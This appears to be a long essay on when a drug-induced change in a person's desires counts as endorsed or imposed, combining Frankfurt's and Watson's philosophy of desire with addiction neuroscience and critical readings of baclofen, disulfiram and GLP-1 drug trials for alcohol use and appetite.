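# Endorsed and Imposed Preference Change: Tests from Addiction Medicine, Psychiatry and Appetite Drugs, and Their Use for AI

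## What it means to change someone's desires

Preference change is a shift in what a person wants, rather than in what they believe or can do. It happens constantly without outside intervention, as when people grow older, fall in love or lose the taste for cigarettes. Medicine can also cause it, on purpose or by accident, so clinicians and researchers working on addiction, psychiatry and appetite drugs have had to ask when such a change benefits a patient and when it is an imposition. Philosophers have argued over much the same question in debates about autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. More recently, the question has come up in research on AI systems that shift what their users want.

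Olivier Ameisen, a French physician with an alcohol problem, clearly wanted to stop wanting alcohol. He had already tried disulfiram, naltrexone, acamprosate and topiramate when he turned to baclofen, a muscle relaxant. *GABAB receptor ligands for the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, a review of drugs that act on the same receptor as baclofen, describes his experiment on himself. He started at the conventional 30 mg a day and increased the dose to 270 mg, at which point he stopped drinking and the craving went, "for the first time in my alcoholic life". That dose made him sleepy, so he reduced it to 120 mg, with 40 mg more in times of stress, and the craving stayed under control. One man's experiment on himself proves little about baclofen, and studies disagree about whether it helps people stay abstinent.

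The other patient appears in *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling*, an analysis of side effects reported by Italian patients and doctors. He was 56 and took pramipexole for Parkinson's disease. Pramipexole is a dopamine agonist, which activates the receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. He was diagnosed with gambling disorder a week after starting the drug, and the problem eased when he stopped. He was also taking three other medicines, and the assessors rated the causal link only as "possible".

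If both drugs did what these accounts suggest, most people would call Ameisen's change welcome and the gambler's an intrusion, but it is harder to say why. If the reason were only that sobriety is good and gambling is bad, a doctor would be justified in changing anyone's desires as long as the result was good. The usual alternative is to base the distinction on the patient's own judgment. An endorsed preference change is one the person approves of, while an imposed preference change happens without, or against, the person's own authority. It is hard to find evidence that distinguishes the two, because the treatment may have changed the person who gives the evidence.

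### Desire, preference, craving and value

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses a deliberately loose notion of desire. On his account, someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want it, while sincerely denying that they do, or while also wanting the opposite. This is useful here because a drug can act on a desire that the patient would disown or has never noticed.

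A preference ranks one option above another. A craving is narrower. *Pharmacological Treatment of Alcohol Cravings*, a review of drug trials, defines it as the desire to experience the effects of a psychoactive substance one has taken before. Calling a desire a craving also implies something about its source, since desires for the same thing can have different sources. In an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, a person may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment or because eating is pleasant.

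Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that people can desire what they do not value at all, where valuing something means judging it good or worthwhile. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even some good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they desire, but the strength of the desire is out of proportion to how much they value it.

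Watson concludes that an unwanted desire gives a person a reason to get rid of it, because frustration hurts, and this closely fits Ameisen's case. Satisfying the desire is one way to get rid of it, and Watson mentions tranquillizers and cold showers as others. Watson also notes that people value some appetites and would lose something if those appetites went away. He imagines a life in which hunger never arises and tasteless capsules supply the nourishment, and he expects readers to feel some discomfort at the thought. So there can be no general rule that less craving is better.

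### Desires, beliefs and behaviour

A model from decision theory, which Watson also uses, helps distinguish a change of desire from related changes. The model assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it. An action's total is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the person takes that action. A rational person takes the action with the highest total.

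Suppose a man is choosing between a bar and an evening at home. Home is worth 6 to him. At the bar, he has an even chance of finding his friends, which is worth 10, or drinking alone, which is worth 4. The bar is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so he goes. If he is told that his friends are away, the bar's value drops to 4 and he stays home because his belief has changed, though his desires are the same. If he is instead given a drug that lowers the value of drinking alone from 4 to 0, the bar's value drops to 5 and he stays home because his desires have changed. If someone instead hides his car keys, he stays home annoyed, because the bar is still worth 7 to him but he can't get there.

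A change in behavior can look the same from the outside whether or not the person's desires have changed. Beliefs and desires are also hard to separate, because new information often produces new wants. A drinker who learns that alcohol is harming his liver, for example, may want to cut down. A rough test is whether the want would disappear if the person came to think the information was false. If it would, the change was mainly in belief.

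People can stop a behaviour while still desiring it, or continue it after most of the desire has gone. Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, describes addiction as drug use that involves craving and impaired control and that persists despite bad consequences. He also points to evidence that addicted people respond to incentives to abstain. Someone who stays sober for a reward may still crave the drug as much as before. *The Use of Very High-Doses of Baclofen for the Treatment of Alcohol-Dependence*, a series of case reports, includes a patient whose desire fell before his drinking stopped. He was a 52-year-old bricklayer who drank four to five litres of strong beer a day. At 200 mg of baclofen his craving had almost gone, but he kept drinking out of ritual "despite an obvious lack of interest for alcohol". Counting only his drinks at that dose would have missed most of the drug's effect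 on his desire. He stopped completely only at 420 mg, then lowered the dose on his own doctor's advice and settled at about a litre a day.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Approving of a change in one's desires is an attitude towards desires, and philosophers' standard terms for such attitudes come from Frankfurt's paper. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Frankfurt thought that only humans can have second-order desires.

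Frankfurt then narrowed the idea of a second-order desire. A physician who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand them better. He has no wish to take the drug, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he could not. Another man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually moves him to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act the person's will, and he calls the wish that a particular first-order desire be one's will a second-order volition. The second man has such a volition, while the physician has only a second-order desire. Frankfurt considers having second-order volitions essential to being a person. They need no moral basis, and he grants that people may form them capriciously.

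He illustrates all this with three drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible urge.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt describes him as "helplessly violated by his own desires" and thinks he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

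The wanton addict has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He may be clever about getting the drug, and he too may both want it and want to refrain, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, in Frankfurt's sense, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. Yet he takes the drug freely, because the desire that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by. In a footnote relevant to imposed change, Frankfurt holds that if another person had deliberately made this man an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

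Before baclofen, Ameisen looks much like the unwilling addict, although his craving need not have been irresistible. How many addicted people resemble him is disputed. Henden cites an American government report that classed 21.1 million people in 2006 as needing treatment for substance use and not getting it. Only 4.5 per cent of them felt they needed it. He takes figures like this to suggest that many addicts are not struggling to stop. That is fair, but the figure doesn't distinguish willing addicts from wanton ones, or either from people who have given up after many attempts to stop.

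Teaching notes from Pomona College raise two of the standard doubts about treating a second-order volition as decisive: why one should stop at the second order, and whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with each other.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued for decades that two processes underlie the pursuit of rewards, wanting (the pull towards a reward) and liking (the pleasure it gives). Frankfurt wrote as if a desire were one thing. Robinson and Berridge's theory, first published in 1993, is that repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine system lastingly over-reactive in vulnerable people, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines.

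In the 1980s, Robinson and Berridge, like most of their field, believed dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. An experiment on rats changed their minds, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). To test their belief, they needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on an animal working for food, so they used facial expressions. Rats, much like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The experimenters used a nerve poison to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the regions thought to matter for reward. Afterwards the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still showed the normal signs of enjoying a sweet solution when it ran into their mouths.

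Further results suggest that the damaged rats were not merely reacting by reflex. They could still learn to dislike the sweet taste after aversion training, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine strengthened their reactions to a different taste. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without seeming to enjoy it more. The two researchers also cite a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

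Robinson and Berridge usually put quotation marks around "wanting" because they do not use the word in its everyday sense. "Wanting" in their sense "need not have a conscious goal", they write in a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were placebo and often insisted they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

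This makes it harder to learn what a drug has done to someone's desires by asking them. They may report their pleasure and conscious wishes accurately and still know little about how strongly they are drawn to something. This also means that a new urge need not come with new enjoyment. If pramipexole drew the man with Parkinson's disease towards gambling, it may not have made gambling any more fun.

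### Three tests and three moments

Medicine and philosophy offer three main ways to judge a change of desire. Under second-order endorsement, a change is acceptable if the person wants to be moved by the resulting desires. Under informed consent, it is acceptable if the person agreed to it beforehand with adequate information and decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and express a choice about a particular treatment. Under reversibility, it is more acceptable the more fully and easily the earlier state would return if the intervention stopped.

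The information needed for consent is fairly well defined. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, list the diagnosis, the aims and expected course of the treatment, its risks and side effects, the alternatives and the consequences of refusing. Consent has to come before the change, but people can be asked at any time whether they endorse it, and their answer depends a good deal on when they are asked.

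When people are asked before the change whether they approve of it, they still have the desires that would be changed. Ameisen approved in advance, since he was already trying to lose his craving when he raised the dose. But people asked this early must judge a condition they have never been in.

During the change, the desire can distort the answer. Watson describes desires that make their object seem worthwhile only while they last. Once calm, the person regrets having been swayed. Henden reports a similar idea from the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks that addicted people judge abstinence to be better when the chance to use is some way off, but change their minds as it draws near. On that view, a doctor could get opposite answers from the same patient on the same day. People may also not realise that something is changing them. Claire, whose story appears in The Independent's *Doctors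 didn’t warn ‘deviant sexual behaviour’ was side effect*, took years to connect her sexual urges with her medicine for restless legs. The urges stopped almost as soon as she gave up the drug, though she still felt ashamed.

After the change, people at least know what they are judging. But if the treatment is ongoing or has lasting effects, the person judging it has already been changed by it. Approval that comes only at this point is later approval, and it has become a practical matter with GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. *The role of dulaglutide in the treatment of alcohol use disorder* (Hill, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes a 44-year-old man seen at a clinic about his weight, who drank some ninety beers a month and was not yet considering a change in his drinking. The paper presents his case as an example of a GLP-1 drug reducing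 alcohol consumption.

Many others may be in his position. *Patient-Reported Changes in Alcohol Use Following GLP-1 Initiation* (Uscher-Pines, Huskamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had taken a GLP-1 drug for their weight or a chronic condition. Nearly half of those who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months, according to *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026). These are self-reports, and some people may have been cutting down anyway as part of a diet. But if the drug did weaken someone's taste for alcohol, and they had never thought of drinking less, they may only have been able to approve of the change afterwards.

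## How medicines for addiction and appetite change what people want

A medicine can stop someone drinking without changing their desire to drink. It can also take the pleasure out of drinking, supply a substitute, or weaken the desire itself. Only some of these effects change what a person wants, so it helps to know whether a drug changed a patient's desires before asking whether the patient endorsed the change.

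### Punishing the drink

Disulfiram, which Ameisen tried before baclofen, makes people ill if they drink alcohol. The liver turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that an enzyme normally clears quickly. Disulfiram blocks that enzyme, so someone who drinks while taking the drug soon flushes, feels sick and has a pounding heart. A severe reaction can be dangerous.

The man in the earlier example valued the bar at 7 and an evening at home at 6. If he takes disulfiram and expects drinking to make him ill, which lowers the bar's value by 5 whether or not his friends turn up, the bar drops to 2 and he stays in. He still wants the drink as much as before, and would go to the bar if he learned that his tablets were placebos. The drug has changed his behaviour by changing what he expects from a drink, which can leave both wanting and liking unchanged. A patient who drank on disulfiram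 several times might come to find alcohol disgusting, much as rats can learn to dislike a sweet taste. But the drug works mainly by deterrence, and a patient who is deterred never has the reaction.

He can also undo the arrangement by skipping the tablet. Disulfiram therefore suits someone who wants to be sober when he takes it in the morning but doesn't trust himself in the evening. In Frankfurt's terms, it helps a second-order volition to win without weakening the desire to drink. It often isn't enough. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, enrolled 108 heavy drinkers in Copenhagen, of whom 19 had already tried disulfiram, 10 acamprosate and 2 naltrexone.

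### Blocking the reward

Naltrexone is an opioid antagonist, meaning that it blocks the receptors heroin and morphine act on. Alcohol acts on these receptors indirectly, by releasing the body's own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking. In someone taking naltrexone, heroin has very little effect and drinking is less enjoyable.

Naltrexone therefore reduces liking first, and wanting may fall later. Some doctors tell patients to take a tablet before drinking instead of abstaining, hoping that repeatedly drinking with less pleasure will reduce the desire to drink. This may not work if, as Robinson and Berridge think, wanting can outlast liking in an addicted person. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, describe the effects of the approved drugs, including naltrexone, as generally small. A meta-analysis that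 Klausen and colleagues cite found that patients on long-acting naltrexone had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those on placebo.

The long-acting form is an injection, so a patient who changes his mind can't skip the next day's dose. That is one reason courts have taken an interest in it.

### Meeting the need in a safer form

Someone dependent on heroin usually wants it partly to avoid withdrawal. Methadone is an agonist, meaning that it activates the same opioid receptors as heroin. A patient swallows it once a day. It acts too slowly to produce the rush of an injection, but lasts long enough to hold off withdrawal until the next dose. Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, which activates the receptor only up to a point however much the patient takes. That makes a fatal overdose less likely. Buprenorphine also binds tightly to the receptor, so heroin taken on top of it has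 little effect.

Whether drugs like methadone change what a patient wants depends on how one describes the desire. The desire for heroin weakens, often a great deal, but the patient still wants an opioid, and the clinic supplies one every morning. Similarly, a person who has just eaten doesn't want food, but we wouldn't say that the meal changed his tastes. Watson listed satisfaction among the ways to get rid of an unwanted desire, and methadone works in this way. An adequate dose also makes heroin less enjoyable, though that isn't its main purpose.

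For many patients this distinction won't matter, because they hated having to find the next dose and now they don't have to. But a patient whose second-order desire was to be free of opioids altogether hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never uses heroin again.

### Lowering the pull

GLP-1 drugs came to addiction medicine by accident, after patients taking them for diabetes or obesity reported less interest in drinking, according to Singh and Das's (2026) editorial on the trials, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*. The gut releases GLP-1 after a meal, and some hindbrain cells also make it. Those cells send fibres to the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, two regions of the dopamine system on which Robinson and Berridge's theory depends. *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a review of animal and human research by Gao, Décarie-Spain and colleagues (2026),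 describes the hormone as a natural brake on eating for pleasure. Animals eat more high-fat food when experimenters block its receptors in either region.

GLP-1 drugs have the opposite effect. In one standard test, a rodent has to press a lever more times for each successive piece of food, and the point at which it gives up shows how hard it will work. GLP-1 drugs lower that point. They also make animals respond less to a signal that sugar is available. Infusing them directly into the ventral tegmental area reduces how much high-fat food the animals eat but not how much ordinary chow, so the animals haven't simply lost their appetite.

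These results are about wanting, and liking is harder to judge. Rodents on a GLP-1 drug lick less at sweet and fatty solutions in short tests, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that they value the taste less. But licking is still a way of pursuing something, unlike the facial reactions that Robinson and Berridge measured. The animal evidence for reduced wanting is fairly clear, but how far liking falls with it is an open question.

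The findings for alcohol are similar. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semaglutide reduces alcohol drinking in mice, rats and vervet monkeys, and that the monkeys drank as much water as before. In male mice, it also reduced the rise in dopamine that alcohol causes in the nucleus accumbens. Another class of diabetes drugs, which slightly raises the body's own GLP-1, had no effect on drinking in rodents, so a small increase in the hormone doesn't seem to be enough.

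### The alcohol trials

The results in people are less clear. *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of a GLP-1 drug for people with this diagnosis. The 127 patients, all seeking treatment, received weekly injections of either 2 mg of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo for 26 weeks, along with cognitive behavioural therapy. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the change in heavy drinking days, defined as days with at least 60 g of alcohol for a man or 48 g for a woman. These days became much rarer in both groups, and exenatide did no better than placebo. Only 58 patients completed the 26 weeks.

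The researchers then divided the patients by body mass index (BMI). Among the 30 with a BMI above 30, the usual threshold for obesity, exenatide reduced heavy drinking days by 23.6 percentage points more than placebo. Among the 52 with a BMI below 25, it increased them by 27.5 points. Later accounts, including Singh and Das's, tend to mention only the first result. Both results come from dividing the data after the fact, and either could be due to chance, so there seems to be little reason to believe only the first.

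Hendershot and colleagues tested semaglutide in 48 people who met the criteria for alcohol use disorder but weren't seeking treatment or actively trying to cut down. Half received semaglutide weekly for nine weeks, at 0.25 mg for four weeks and then 0.5 mg, with the option of 1 mg in the last week. These doses are low compared with the usual dose for weight loss, which goes up to 2.4 mg.

Before treatment and again near the end, the volunteers sat in a laboratory with their favourite drink. They could earn money by delaying their first sip for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less and had a lower peak breath alcohol level than those on placebo, with medium to large effect sizes. They did not wait longer before starting, and they were no more likely to refuse the drink. At home, the semaglutide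 group had fewer drinks on the days they drank, a steeper fall in heavy drinking days and less craving, but they drank on just as many days. Their average number of drinks per day, including days without alcohol, was not significantly lower than the placebo group's.

Hendershot and colleagues point out that these people drank less without trying to. But they had agreed to take part in a study of the drug, unlike a patient whose doctor prescribes it for weight loss and never mentions alcohol.

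The Copenhagen trial of semaglutide was larger and longer, and its primary outcome was the change in heavy drinking days. Following the exenatide subgroup result, Klausen and colleagues enrolled only people with obesity, all seeking treatment and most with severe alcohol use disorder. For 26 weeks, 54 patients received semaglutide, building up to 2.4 mg a week, and 54 received placebo. Everyone could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo. After adjustment for how much each patient drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month.

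The semaglutide group started with heavy drinking on about 57 per cent of days, and this fell by 41 percentage points, which removed roughly seven in ten of their heavy drinking days. Some summaries misreport this fall, including NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), a statement from the American health research agency, which gives it as a 41.1 per cent reduction. The placebo group's heavy drinking days fell by nearly half, which shows how much people improve in these trials without the drug.

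The placebo group reported drinking about a kilogram less pure alcohol a month than at the start, but their average level of phosphatidylethanol, a substance that forms in the blood after drinking, did not change. In the semaglutide group it fell. Some of the placebo group's improvement may therefore have been only in what they told the researchers. The blood results strengthen the evidence that semaglutide reduced drinking. They are also a reason to trust self-reports less, including reports of craving.

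The fourth trial tested semaglutide as a daily tablet. Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado gave 50 adults seeking treatment either a placebo or semaglutide, at 3 mg a day for four weeks and then 7 mg for another four. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that the trial missed its primary outcome, a laboratory measure of craving, and that drinks per calendar day did not fall significantly. But heavy drinking days, drinks per drinking day, everyday craving and self-reported harm from alcohol did fall significantly.

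Singh and Das conclude that these drugs may work "more like a brake on escalation and binge intensity" than a switch that produces abstinence. The two smaller semaglutide trials fit that conclusion well. In the Copenhagen trial, the share of days without alcohol did rise about ten percentage points more on semaglutide, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

People without a drinking problem may notice little change in their drinking on GLP-1 drugs. Woo and colleagues describe a study by Palzes and colleagues, who used health records to compare 1,214 people on the drugs with 1,063 similar people not taking them. No one in either group had alcohol use disorder. Those on the drugs cut down by 1.81 drinks a week and the others by 1.38, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A survey of only people on the drugs would not have shown that the others also cut down.

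### What the craving scales measured

All three semaglutide trials used the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale, a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. Patients rate how often they thought about drinking over the past week, how strong the craving was, how long it lasted, how hard it would have been to resist a drink, and their craving overall. In the Copenhagen trial, the score fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo.

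That is a real difference, but the score mixes the strength of a desire with the ability to resist it. A patient who craved alcohol as much as ever but had learned in therapy to let the craving pass without drinking would also score lower. And since patients fill in the scale themselves, it can only detect desires they have noticed.

Schacht's team chose a more direct test as their primary outcome. Participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026). At week six, the ratings on semaglutide and placebo did not differ significantly. However, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* that the semaglutide group scored lower on a longer craving questionnaire that same week. The researchers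 wondered whether one question was enough to measure craving, and it may not have been. Semaglutide may also reduce how often people think about drinking during the week but do little to reduce craving when they have a drink in front of them. A trial of 50 people can't settle which explanation is right, and the questionnaire result should not replace the primary outcome just because it is more favourable.

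Some patients in the exenatide trial had brain scans. At week 26, the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens, responded less to alcohol cues in the exenatide group than in the placebo group. Klausen and colleagues infer that the cues had lost their incentive salience, which is Robinson and Berridge's term for the power to make someone want something. But patients' average rating of their own craving during the scans fell from 30.6 to 14.8 on exenatide and from 33.5 to 13.6 on placebo, so the drug reduced reported craving no more than placebo did. Robinson and Berridge's theory allows for changes in wanting that people don't notice. However, exenatide didn't reduce heavy drinking overall either, and without a difference in reported craving or behavior, the scans are weak evidence that the drug changed what patients wanted.

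### Nausea, fullness and guesswork

People on semaglutide may drink less because they feel ill. In the Copenhagen trial, 57 per cent of the semaglutide group reported nausea, against 7 per cent on placebo, and 24 per cent developed an aversion to food, against 2 per cent. Klausen and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because the stomach trouble mostly passed and the reduction in drinking lasted. But someone who was sick after a glass of wine in the third week might still avoid wine in the twentieth, in which case semaglutide would be working partly as disulfiram does. The researchers did not systematically record how severe the nausea was, so they could not check whether the sickest patients had cut down most.

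Other results count against nausea as the explanation, though. Nausea affected 37 per cent of patients on exenatide and 15 per cent on placebo, yet exenatide didn't reduce heavy drinking overall. In the tablet trial, side effects were about as common in both groups. In the animal work, activating GLP-1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens made meals smaller without any sign that the animals found the food unpleasant.

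Weight loss might also explain the fall in drinking. In Copenhagen, the semaglutide group lost 11.2 kg on average and the placebo group 2.2 kg. Patients on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to have a larger fall in heavy drinking days (a correlation of 0.40 in absolute value), but there was no such link in the placebo group. Losing weight may reduce drinking, or some people may respond strongly to the drug and so both lose weight and want alcohol less. Only three patients on semaglutide lost less than 2.5 kg, too few to separate these explanations. The tablet trial helps separate them, because the semaglutide group had fewer heavy drinking days even though the groups' weight changes did not differ significantly.

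Fullness seems to me a better rival explanation than either. GLP-1 drugs slow stomach emptying, and a person who feels full early will probably stop after two beers instead of six. People would then drink less in a sitting but on the same number of days, which is what Hendershot and colleagues found. They mention fullness as a possible reason for their laboratory results. Fullness is less able to explain why people craved alcohol less during the week.

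Patients' expectations are another possible source of bias. To hide who was getting semaglutide, the Copenhagen team had patients wear blindfolds, and headphones playing music so that they would not hear the injection pen click. But people know what these drugs are supposed to do and can weigh themselves. Five patients dropped out of the placebo group after getting semaglutide prescribed elsewhere. In the tablet trial, people on placebo were more likely than those on semaglutide to guess their group correctly. Patients who work out that they are on placebo may well report more craving, but they can't misreport their level of phosphatidylethanol, a marker of drinking measured in the blood. The evidence that semaglutide reduces drinking is therefore better than the evidence that it reduces the desire to drink.

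### Food noise

Most people who take GLP-1 drugs do so for diabetes or weight, and many of them say the drugs stopped their "food noise". Patients and doctors use the term for unwanted thoughts about food that keep coming back, often when the person isn't hungry. For example, someone who has just finished lunch might think about the biscuits in the cupboard, decide not to have one, and have to decide again ten minutes later.

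Food noise is close to wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, since a cue such as the sight of the cupboard can set it off and it need not bring any pleasure. It differs from their wanting in that people are well aware of it. Calling it "noise" also implies that the person would rather not have these thoughts. A keen cook who spends the whole afternoon thinking about dinner has no food noise if she enjoys those thoughts.

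A patient who says that a drug has quieted her food noise is both describing a change and endorsing it, which is informative about her. But a researcher who measured only food noise would miss that the drug had also taken away the cook's pleasant afternoons, because those never counted as noise.

### Do the drugs dull pleasure in general?

GLP-1 drugs might make everything slightly less appealing if they act on a reward system shared by food, alcohol, cocaine and nicotine. Psychiatrists call a general loss of pleasure or interest anhedonia. Animal studies give some grounds for concern. GLP-1 drugs reduce the dopamine response to several addictive drugs, and Gao and colleagues report both increases and decreases in anxiety-like behaviour. In the Copenhagen trial, 32 per cent of people on semaglutide had fatigue, against 19 per cent of the comparison group.

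The effect also seems to be selective. The monkeys kept drinking water, and the rodents kept eating chow. Rats on a GLP-1 drug took less oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, but the oxycodone still relieved their pain. Smokers provide a better test, because a drug that made everything less appealing should make cigarettes less appealing too. In a 12-week trial, 255 smokers who were trying to quit took either dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, or a placebo. Woo and colleagues report that dulaglutide reduced their drinking by 29 per cent, but it did not help them quit smoking. *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a systematic review, reports that 43 per cent of the dulaglutide group and 41 per cent of the placebo group were abstinent from smoking at week 24, and 32 per cent of each group at week 52. The semaglutide trials are less consistent. Hendershot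 and colleagues saw a greater fall in cigarette use with semaglutide than with placebo among their 13 smokers, the Copenhagen team saw no effect among 31, and cannabis users in the tablet trial used cannabis on fewer days.

The limited direct evidence about mood is reassuring. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores. In the Copenhagen trial, ratings of psychological health improved somewhat more on semaglutide than on placebo, though overall quality of life did not. One patient developed depression and one had suicidal thoughts, both in the placebo group.

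But the Copenhagen team had excluded people with severe mental disorders, and a depression questionnaire can miss a loss of pleasure. A man can stop looking forward to Friday's curry without being depressed, and if he had been drinking himself into hospital, his quality of life may well have gone up. Researchers will have to ask about pleasure separately. Woo and colleagues list a planned two-week study of semaglutide and naltrexone in 45 patients that will include a measure of anhedonia.

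### The warning from rimonabant

Rimonabant, an earlier appetite drug, shows why the question matters. It blocked the receptor through which cannabis and the body's own cannabis-like substances increase appetite. Sanofi-Aventis began selling it in Europe in 2006 to treat obesity, and people who took it lost weight. In 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales after concluding that rimonabant roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders. The main concerns were depression and anxiety. The company withdrew the drug, which American regulators had never approved.

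GLP-1 drugs act on a different receptor, so rimonabant's failure doesn't predict theirs. They have also been used for longer. American regulators approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021, and millions of people have taken it. But rimonabant's history is still a reason for caution about trial evidence, because serious psychiatric problems turned out to be more common in ordinary use than its original trials had suggested. A trial that leaves out people with severe mental disorders provides little evidence about how a drug will affect them, and people with alcohol problems often have other psychiatric problems too.

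### The dispute over Ozempic

Ozempic is Novo Nordisk's brand name for semaglutide sold as a diabetes drug, but it has become the popular name for taking any of these drugs to lose weight. The bioethicists Ryan and Savulescu have defended prescribing them. As far as desire is concerned, the case for prescribing is easy to make. For example, a woman who has fought her appetite for twenty years asks for a drug to reduce it, and she approves of the change both before and after it happens. Telling her to use willpower instead demands an effort that people with smaller appetites never have to make.

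Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen have replied on structural grounds. An objection of this kind starts with where the appetite came from. If cheap and heavily advertised food has made a whole population overeat, a weekly injection changes the people without changing the food. I think this is a weak reason to refuse this woman treatment, because she can't wait for a better food policy and going without the drug would not bring one closer. The objection is stronger against a government that pays for the injections and then treats the problem as solved. It also suggests that her approval of the drug depends on her surroundings. She wants a smaller appetite given where she lives, and might have been content with her original appetite in other surroundings.

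Freeman and Emerick raise the deeper problem of social pressure, which can produce a person's approval of the change. Someone may want to want less food because she has absorbed other people's contempt for her body. Her second-order desire is sincere, and Frankfurt's account would accept it, since he cares whether a person's desires align, not how they came to align. The drugs may add to the pressure, because once an effective treatment exists, other people can start to regard a large body as a choice.

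Greer is concerned with food narratives. People tell stories about themselves through food, such as a grandmother's cooking or the meal after a funeral. "Food noise" belongs to a different story, in which appetite is interference. That story may be right for a patient worn out by thoughts of biscuits, but Watson's imagined life of tasteless capsules suggests that it leaves out what food gives people besides nutrition. A patient who can now eat only three mouthfuls of her mother's lamb has lost some of this, and she may regret it while still being glad that she takes the drug.

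Another argument is that quieting a desire is different from mastering it. Someone who masters a desire still feels it but acts otherwise, and may get better at this with practice, whereas someone on semaglutide may simply feel less desire. In Hendershot's laboratory sessions, volunteers on semaglutide drank less once they had started, but they were no better at putting off the first drink for money, which was the part of the session that required restraint. This is a little evidence that the drug can reduce desire without improving restraint. If so, a person who stops taking it may face the old desire with no more practice at resisting it than before.

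Mastering a desire isn't necessarily better than being rid of it. Aristotle ranked the temperate person, who has no excessive appetites to fight, above the self-controlled person, who has them and resists them. He thought temperance had to come from training, which an injection doesn't provide. But a patient can have both the drug and the training. In the Copenhagen trial, the semaglutide group attended an average of almost seven therapy sessions on subjects such as craving and relapse, and it is presumably easier to practise resisting a desire once it is weaker.

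The comparison also depends on the patient already struggling with the desire. Hendershot's volunteers weren't trying to drink less, but semaglutide reduced their craving for alcohol. Whether that was good for them depends on what they thought of the craving, and nobody seems to have asked them.

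## Second-order endorsement as a test

Hendershot and colleagues measured how strongly their volunteers craved alcohol. To learn whether the volunteers endorsed losing some of that craving, the researchers would also have had to ask which desires the volunteers wanted to act on. A clinician can test for endorsement by identifying the desire that the treatment changes, such as a desire to drink in the evening, and asking the patient which desire he wants to be moved by when evening comes. She then compares his answer with what actually moves him, with and without the treatment. The change is endorsed if the treatment brings the two closer together and imposed if it drives them apart.

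People often shorten the middle step to "What do you want to want?", but this doesn't distinguish wanting to act on a desire from wanting to keep having it. Watson describes a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, though he values sex and considers giving it up a loss. Another man thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing good in them. Neither wants to act on his sexual desire. A drug that abolished it would suit the second man, but the first might well refuse it. A clinician prescribing disulfiram needs to ask only whether the patient wants to act on the desire, because the drug leaves the desire alone. For baclofen or semaglutide, the clinician also needs to ask whether the patient wants to keep having the desire.

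### The unwilling and the willing addict

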